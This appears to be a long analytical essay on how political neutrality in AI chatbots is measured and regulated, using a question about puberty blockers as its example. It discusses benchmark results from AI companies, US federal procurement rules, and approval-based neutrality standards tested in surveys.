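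OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and it attributes the low rate partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political responses alone could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 dealt with politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses mirrored requests instead. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. A pair on this subject might ask for one persuasive essay in favour of letting 13-year-olds take blockers and another against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test, scored three things:

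- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both responses;
- opposing perspectives, meaning that a response acknowledges counterarguments;
- refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged the other side much less often, and even Opus 4.1, which did so most, did it in only 46% of responses. A model can therefore help both sides equally by giving each a one-sided essay. Such an essay is reasonable for someone preparing a debate, but a parent deciding about treatment also needs the opposing arguments.

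The demand for equally strong evidence is also a problem for factual questions. Suppose one user asks what research shows that puberty blockers slow the gain in bone density, and another asks what research shows that they don't. An honest chatbot can give the first user more evidence. A grader could mark it down for this difference, although padding the second answer would be false balance.

Both companies used their own models as graders, so the grading may not be independent. Anthropic checked its results with other graders and found that GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, the agreement was 85%. This shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could still miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the models sometimes disagreed because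 GPT-5 passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A polite paragraph about puberty blockers that avoids the user's question could also pass.

Anthropic published Grok's 96% score a month after Grok had described giving children puberty blockers as child abuse. The two are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still give a harsh verdict when someone on X asks for one. Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers mainly American politics and only single exchanges, and that other measures might give quite different results. All these scores are about a year old.

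### What a 30-word limit does to the score

The Washington Post's 2026 test shows how much a score can depend on its instructions. The newspaper's reporters checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. A writer on an online forum then repeated the test with two of the models, removing the instructions in stages. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

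| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeated without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Repeated without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, leaving out fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question was "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Opposing conquest counted as left-leaning, though most Republicans oppose it too.

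None of the instructions mentioned politics. The word limit left less room for a second argument. Another instruction told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The writer suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, but that difference was within the margin of error.

Here is the test answer, with its known error corrected, in exactly 30 words:

> Puberty blockers pause puberty. Some major medical associations support them for selected adolescents with gender dysphoria, but reviews rate the evidence of mental-health benefit as low or very low certainty.

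The shortened answer still mentions both the associations and the reviews, so the newspaper's method would probably count it as balanced. But it no longer mentions bone density, fertility, the law or the advice to see a specialist. A supporter of restriction could fairly complain that it leaves out every physical risk, even with a perfect score for balance.

Counting arguments also doesn't measure how much weight an answer gives them, and an answer can present two cases but clearly favor one. When the forum writer had other AI models rescore GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, about 73% leaned left to some degree, but only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious attention. The writer checked only a sample of the scores by hand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

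The newspaper's length limit was artificial for someone typing into ChatGPT, but many people get answers about that long from search summaries or voice assistants. A developer should test each product at the length its users will see. Results for a 30-word summary shouldn't be used to make claims about the full chatbot, or vice versa.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025).

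The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Both camps could accept this rule for the test answer, and it supports the correction to "low or very low certainty".

The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order explains DEI only in its opening statement of purpose, not in its list of definitions. That statement calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists "transgenderism" among its concepts. The binding rule doesn't mention "transgenderism", but an official who wants to know what the rule covers is likely to consult the statement of purpose.

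The order also doesn't define "transgenderism." If the word means a specific claim, such as that sex never matters in medicine, the test answer has nothing to remove. If it means the whole idea that a person's gender identity can differ from their sex, any answer that treats transition as a reasonable option might be suspect. Supporters of access have no reason to accept a rule as neutral when it lists one of their central ideas as a dogma. Supporters of restriction would have the same complaint about an order that listed "gender-critical ideology" and nothing from the other side.

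Later documents moved away from this language. That December, the White House budget director issued guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeated both principles but left out "such as DEI" and never mentioned "transgenderism". Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents and a way for users to report biased outputs. They may also ask for test results. Vought gives the example of tests that use pairs of political prompts, so a company could submit something like Anthropic's scores. A critic writing for Lawfare objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves.

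The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then wrote a contract clause. The March 2026 draft again listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft dropped the example but kept the ban on dogmas, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final version, in force since 19 October, instead calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

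FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that this "could mean very different things to different people". The phrase could still revive the dispute, because a reviewer might apply it to "gender-affirming care" or to "sex-rejecting procedures", the government's own term.

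These rules cover only what the government buys, and the order states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate private models. But a company that sells one model to everybody may prefer to adjust it once, so the rules could also affect the answer a parent gets at home. The order remains in force, so its wording still matters to anyone interpreting the milder documents that followed.

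### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues think every standard of this kind must fall short. They argue that a commitment to neutrality already favours values such as tolerance, and that no point between left and right is neutral, because a moderate view is a political position too. Staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. The technical obstacles are that people with opinions write the training data and rate the outputs, and that a model that is neutral on average may still favour one side in a single reply.

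Their argument fits some parts of the test answer better than others. If one person claims that the York team behind the Cass Review used two studies of blockers and hormones and another gives the correct figure of 60, the fair answer is 60. The midpoint, 31, would be wrong and no more neutral than either figure. Similarly, "blockers slow the gain in bone density" is a factual claim rather than a moderate position between two camps, so a developer can check it against research without settling a question of political philosophy.

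The argument is much stronger on the choice of facts. An answer that opens with the medical associations gives a parent a different impression from one that opens with the evidence, and any other order would also emphasize something. A recommendation for or against the drug would also involve values. Fisher and colleagues are right that silence has effects, but which side it helps depends on where the parent lives, because a parent who learns nothing is less likely to question either a legal ban on blockers or a clinic that readily prescribes them.

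They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree. Refusal and avoidance are two of their eight methods. The others would work out like this for a question about blockers:

- **Present every reasonable view.** This suits the question of whether minors should have access, but can create false balance on matters of fact.
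- **Label the bias in an answer.** A chatbot could add, "This answer gives more weight to systematic reviews than to medical associations." Fisher and colleagues caution that people can be influenced by a bias they know about.
- **Treat all users alike.** In their notation, *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that question *x* gets about the same answer whatever the system knows about the person asking. The medical facts should pass this test. The paragraph about the law should fail it, because a parent in London needs different information from one in Texas.
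- **Reflect each user's own views.** Two parents would then hear opposite accounts of the same drug, which might be tolerable for opinions but not for its effects on bones.
- **Publish the system's known biases.** This would help auditors and clinics more than a parent, who is unlikely to read the documents.
- **Rely on a variety of chatbots with different leanings.** It works only for parents who consult several of them and can tell which one is right.

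Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing between some of these methods, but they recognise that questions with a factual core are difficult. They note that the tree is easier to apply to "Where can I vote?" than to "Is climate change caused by human activity?" A parent's question about puberty blockers is harder still, because part of it has a factual answer, part has an uncertain one and part depends on what the family values. Using one method for the whole answer will be wrong for at least one part, so the developer has to choose a method for each sentence.

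Nobody can say exactly what a neutral answer would be, so it is unclear how a developer could approximate one. Some changes don't require knowing. Correcting a factual error improves the answer whichever side benefits, and replacing a loaded term with a plainer one that gives the parent the same information probably does too. But the developer may have no way to tell whether opening with the associations or with the evidence is closer to neutral, and can only choose one and be ready to explain why.

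## Neutrality standards that ask both camps to approve

A developer can also leave the judgement to readers by showing several answers to both camps and choosing one that both can accept. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls this standard maximum equal approval. He based it on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main parties agree their views are presented accurately, even if they still disagree with one another.

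Stray also considers a simpler goal, a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. He rejects it because such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments. For example, a parent who believes studies have proved that puberty blockers work should become less sure after learning how weak the evidence is. A chatbot trained to prevent that change would have to leave that information out.

### How the rule picks an answer

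Suppose people in both camps say how far they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, disagreement as 0.25, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A camp's approval score is the average of its members' ratings. Call the score from supporters of access *s*₁ and the score from supporters of restriction *s*₂. (Neither is the slant *s* of the earlier calculations.)

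The developer begins by discarding every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other one scores higher with one camp and at least as high with the other camp. Economists call what remains the Pareto frontier. From the frontier, the developer picks the answer *y* that makes the difference between the camps smallest:

*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Here are three invented answers to the parent's question:

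| Answer | Supporters of access | Supporters of restriction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for access | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Stays vague | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both camps approve of the vague answer equally, but the developer discards it before comparing differences in approval because the answer with both cases scores higher with each camp. Without that step, the vague answer would win, or tie with a rude answer that scored 0.05 with both camps. The answer that argues for access stays on the frontier because no other answer scores as high with supporters of access, but the two camps' scores for it differ by far too much.

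In theory, the rule leads to a single level of approval. If a developer could try endless small changes of wording, the frontier would be a nearly continuous curve from the answers one camp likes best to the answers the other likes best. The curve would cross the line where both camps' scores are equal, and it could cross only once. If two answers on that line had different scores, both camps would prefer the higher-scoring one, so the other would not be on the frontier.

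With only a few answers to choose from, the rule can give odd results. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 with supporters of access and 0.70 with supporters of restriction, and another scores 0.68 and 0.71. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so the rule picks the second because its two scores are closer. Compared with the first answer, that lowers the score among supporters of access by 0.22 and raises it among supporters of restriction by only 0.01. A developer could avoid this by choosing the answer whose lower score is highest, which here is the first, with 0.70 against 0.68. Researchers who tested the standard also tried this version, and it made little difference to which answers won.

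### The test on American political issues

That test, from May 2026, covered 20 American political issues and had 7,434 participants. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, and the questions ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced answer that gave the two sides equally long paragraphs and ended with the trade-offs.

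Each participant rated four answers on different issues. The researchers sorted people by their own position on the issue, not by party, and labelled one position conservative and the other liberal. These are the average approval scores over all 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
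| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Both camps liked the balanced answers nearly as much as they liked answers that argued only for their own side, with approval falling by less than 10% in each camp. The balanced answers were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12. Ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini or Claude won on the other eight.

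Grok did about as badly as the vague answer in the invented example. Its two average scores are almost equal, but other answers beat it on 19 of the 20 issues. The averages also hide large swings between issues. Grok's answers leaned conservative on transgender athletes and deportation, and liberal on abortion and affirmative action.

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both camps. These scores are mean ratings, not the share of people who approved. A camp would score 0.68 if 72% of its members agreed with the statement and the rest were neutral, but also if 68% strongly agreed and 32% strongly disagreed.

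A score of 0.68 means that the share who approved, *p*, could be anywhere from 36% to 91%. It is 36% if everyone who approved did so strongly and everyone else was neutral (0.5 + 0.5*p* = 0.68). It is 91% if everyone who approved did so only mildly and everyone else strongly disagreed (0.75*p* = 0.68).

Stray's original proposal measured the share of people on each side who thought an answer fairly included their view. He guessed that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. The balanced answers did better than that, even at the lowest share consistent with their average, though Gaza was not among the 20 issues.

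The results for single issues are less precise than the overall averages. Participants gave 29,736 ratings, or about 186 for each kind of answer on each issue, which is 93 from each camp if they split evenly. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the margin of error on one camp's score is about ±0.06. The study is good evidence that balanced answers can win broad approval, but each of the 1,600 texts had only about 19 ratings, so a developer can't learn much from it about any one text.

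### Readers who don't want the other side included

Some camps' approval dropped much more than the average when the answer was balanced. On abortion, approval on the conservative side was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued the conservative case. On moving money from the police to social services, approval on the liberal side was 14% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued the liberal case. Every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph, and the researchers attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

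Supporters of access or restriction who think the other side's case endangers children might react the same way to a balanced answer on blockers. Better wording for the paragraph presenting that case wouldn't help much, because they object to its inclusion.

But people rated balanced answers almost as fair as answers for their own side, with average agreement that "This AI response is fair" at most 2% lower. Some participants apparently thought an answer was fair but didn't approve of it. A developer may therefore get a more favourable result for the same answer by asking about fairness rather than approval.

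### Why broad approval doesn't rule out the hostile media effect

Participants also said whether each answer was "biased against my view". On average, both camps leaned towards saying that the balanced answers weren't. This is some evidence against a strong absolute effect.

A weaker effect could still have existed. Someone who thinks an answer leans slightly toward their opponents may not call it biased, and may approve of it because it is clear and polite. The statement also gave people no way to report a slant in their own favour, so the researchers couldn't measure how far apart the camps were the way the news experiments did.

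The participants may also have cared less about the issues than the people who write to developers. They received $2.25 to $3.00 for a survey of about ten minutes, and rated answers on four issues chosen at random. Someone with a firm opinion on carbon taxes may never have argued about them. Hansen and Kim found a stronger hostile media effect among more involved people. The survey attributed each answer only to "an AI", so participants could not react to a company's reputation.

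Balanced answers were rated well on average, but about 4% of their ratings were very low, with a mean of 0.25 or less across the survey's seven statements. At that rate, a widely read answer will have enough unhappy readers to draw steady complaints even from a camp that mostly finds it acceptable.

### From transgender athletes to puberty blockers

The study's only transgender issue was whether athletes should have to compete on teams that match the sex recorded at their birth. It was one of the issues with lower approval, although at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both camps. Some of the questions were hostile, such as one to people who wanted trans women out of the Olympics: "where are all those gold medals you thought they'd win?" Across the study, answers to charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, so a parent's calm question about puberty blockers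 may be easier to answer in a way both camps accept.

Views on trans athletes are a poor guide to views on gender medicine. Someone may want trans women kept out of women's races and still think a 13-year-old should have access to puberty blockers. Most participants in the study held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Abortion may be a closer comparison because it is also a disputed medical treatment. If so, a balanced answer on blockers could lose much more than 10% of one camp's approval.

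The researchers also chose to ask about values rather than facts. For example, they asked whether people favour a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. In gender medicine, their approach would cover a question like "Should minors have access to puberty blockers?" but not "Do puberty blockers slow the gain in bone density?"

If a developer used the balanced format for the whole test answer, the reviewers' grades would probably go in the paragraph arguing for restriction, where they would look like one camp's opinion. The developer could instead state the medical findings first, without attributing them to either camp, and present both sides only on what should follow from them.

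The researchers have released their questions, answers and ratings, so a developer can look up how each camp rated the answers on athletes. The developer would need a new survey to find out how people would rate an answer on puberty blockers.

### Whether approval can reward a false answer

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The researchers reply that each camp will object to the other's misleading arguments, which should make the winning answer more accurate. They cite work in which political motives helped ordinary people check facts, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their standard has this effect. Stray makes a similar argument, but only for debates in which the participants care about accuracy.

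Their reply works best for errors that favour one camp and that the other can recognise. It doesn't cover errors that both camps welcome. Suppose a chatbot answered, "A British trial will soon settle whether blockers are right for these children." Each camp might expect the trial to prove it right, so neither would have much reason to object. But the sentence is false, because the trial is too short to measure adult fertility. Both camps could also approve an answer with errors that only a specialist would notice.

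Participants' comments suggest that they rewarded clear writing more than accuracy. Of the comments on balanced answers they liked, 72% praised clear and concise writing and 13% praised accuracy. Of the comments on balanced answers they disliked, 4% mentioned factual errors, though there may have been few to notice. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the comments.

The remedy is to check the facts first and apply the rule only to answers that pass. In the invented example, if the answer with both cases contained the false sentence about the trial, the developer would remove that answer from the list, and the vague answer would win with 0.60 from each camp. That would be a reason to write a better accurate answer rather than bring back the false one.

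### A camp that is harder to please

The rule also favours whichever camp gives lower ratings. Suppose supporters of access rate a balanced answer 0.68 and supporters of restriction rate it 0.69, while an answer that leans towards restriction gets 0.58 and 0.76. The balanced answer wins. If supporters of restriction then rated every answer 0.20 lower, the scores would become 0.68 and 0.49 for the balanced answer, and 0.58 and 0.56 for the leaning one, so the leaning answer would win. A camp that knew its ratings decided the text could lower them on purpose, but general distrust of AI would have the same effect.

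The hostile media effect could have the same result. In the earlier notation, supporters of access see a slant of *s* − *a*, and supporters of restriction see *s* + *b*. If each camp's approval falls at the same rate as the perceived slant against it grows, the two scores are equal when *a* − *s* = *s* + *b*, which gives

*s* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

If both camps misread the text by the same amount, the rule picks a neutral answer. Otherwise, it picks one that favours the camp that misreads more. For example, if supporters of access misread the text by 1.5 points and their opponents by 0.5, the rule picks an answer that actually leans half a point towards access.

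In the American study, the two camps gave the balanced answers almost the same average score, so neither seems to have been much harsher overall. The result could differ on gender medicine. The researchers defend equal approval as a fair starting point that people might choose if they did not know which camp they would be in. They accept that weighting the camps' approval unequally may sometimes be better.

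### Who counts as a side

The researchers assumed two sides for each issue, but gender medicine has more. People who would allow puberty blockers only in research and people who would ban them entirely both support restrictions, but they might want different answers. Suppose the first group is 35% of the public and rates an answer 0.80, while the second is 25% and rates it 0.45. Their combined score is 0.65, which looks like mild approval even though the second group dislikes the answer.

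The researchers suggest a method from voting theory as a fairer way to identify the sides. The developer sets *k*, the number of positions an answer has room for, and any group with similar enough views that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed to have its position represented. Suppose the remaining 40% of the public favours access after assessment. With room for three positions, a group needs 33%, so the cases for access and for research are guaranteed a place but the case for a ban is not. With room for four, a group needs 25%, so all three are guaranteed a place. The length of the answer could therefore determine whether a parent hears the case for a ban.

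This method counts the people who hold a view, regardless of how good the view is. Stray bases his standard on people's equal dignity, and says it doesn't require their opinions to be equally sound. Critics object that repeating a harmful idea spreads it. The researchers reply that an idea with enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy has already spread, and that people shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. The researchers would still exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

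Their reply is more convincing for a debate about the law than for a consultation about a child. Citizens arguing over a ban need to hear from each other, while a parent needs to hear a view if it could affect the family's decision or the treatment available to them. The number of people who hold a view is only a rough guide to whether a parent needs to hear it.

### Whether patients should count for more

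Patients live with the consequences of treatment or of going without it, which is a reason to give their ratings more weight. They may also notice things that others miss, as trans members of the team did in the audit by Scheuerman and colleagues.

The researchers consider a related criticism, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the power of the stronger one. They reply that their standard gives the smaller side of an issue the same weight as the larger, that people disagree about which side has more power, and that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source. These replies don't help a small group within a camp. If patients make up 1% of the supporters of access who rate an answer, and all of them switch from strong approval to strong disapproval, the camp's score falls by only 0.01.

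Giving patients extra weight would raise the question of which patients. Someone who is happy with treatment, someone who has detransitioned and someone still waiting for a first appointment may object to different sentences. A developer could survey these groups separately and ask each what is wrong or missing. The developer would need to correct any confirmed fault, even if only three people had reported it, and wouldn't have to decide how much weight to give patients.

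### What rewriting can change

If no answer scores well with both camps, a developer can try rewriting one. *Can AI Debias the News?* reports two experiments that tested whether partisan news becomes more acceptable to the other side when a language model rewrites it. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American channel. They chose the ten that conservatives in a pilot survey had trusted least.

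In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones, such as changing Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to "criticism". The researchers showed the ten headlines to 176 Republicans, choosing at random whether each appeared in its original or rewritten form. The rewriting had no detectable effect on perceived bias or on trust, which rose by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17).

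A separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the rewritten ones as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the originals. People seem to notice milder wording when they can compare it with the original, but someone reading a chatbot's answer has nothing to compare it with.

In the second experiment, the model could also change how a headline presented the issue, and it was instructed to use "a conservative communication style". One headline's description of Trump's action changed from "a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination". Among the 176 conservative participants, trust rose by 0.37 points (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.48), and perceived bias fell by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 6. The 172 liberal participants also trusted the new versions slightly more than the originals, by 0.16 points.

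These gains are modest, since 0.37 points is about 6% of the scale. Some of the gain may have come from changing the message. Other conservatives who compared the originals with the reframed versions thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the word swaps. "Viewed as permitting discrimination" is a weaker claim than the original. A similar edit to the test answer, such as "the evidence is viewed by some as uncertain", would make the reviewers' grades sound like a matter of opinion.

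The researchers had o3-mini simulate each participant to see how well it could predict the effect of its own rewriting. The simulated conservatives saw a clear improvement from the word swaps, but real ones did not. For the reframed headlines, the bias they perceived fell by 0.96 points, nearly three times the real change. Three of the six models tested this way also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

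### A revision of the test answer

On this evidence, softening single words in the test answer, such as changing "restricted" to "limited", would probably achieve little. Changing how the answer presents the disagreement is more promising, provided that the facts stay the same. In the corrected version of the answer, the developer could leave the sentence on systematic reviews as it is and add two sentences after it:

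> Supporters of the treatment argue that waiting also causes harm, because puberty brings permanent changes. Those who want it restricted argue that an unproven benefit does not justify the risks to bone density and fertility.

The MSNBC headlines were rewritten to suit one camp, but these sentences give a reason from each camp. They attribute the arguments about what to do and state the medical findings without attribution. A supporter of access might still object that the second sentence will frighten parents, and a supporter of restriction might object that the first makes an experiment sound urgent.

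To retest the answer, the developer would recruit new people from both camps and randomly show each person the corrected answer with or without the addition. Participants would rate how much they approve of the answer and rate its slant from −3 to +3, as in the earlier rating test. They would also say whether, according to the answer, researchers know that blockers improve mental health. If approval ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the developer needs about 280 people per camp for each version, or 1,120 in all, to measure a change in one camp's score to within ±0.05. Recruiting some campaigners too, and reporting their ratings separately, would be worthwhile because ordinary survey participants may be easier to please.

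Suppose the corrected answer scores 0.61 with supporters of access and 0.62 with supporters of restriction. If the addition raises these scores to 0.67 and 0.68, the developer should use the new version because it scores higher with both camps. If the scores become 0.60 and 0.70, neither version scores higher with both camps, and under the rule the developer keeps the old one because its scores are closer together. If more parents come away thinking that blockers are known to work, the developer should reject the addition even if both scores rise.
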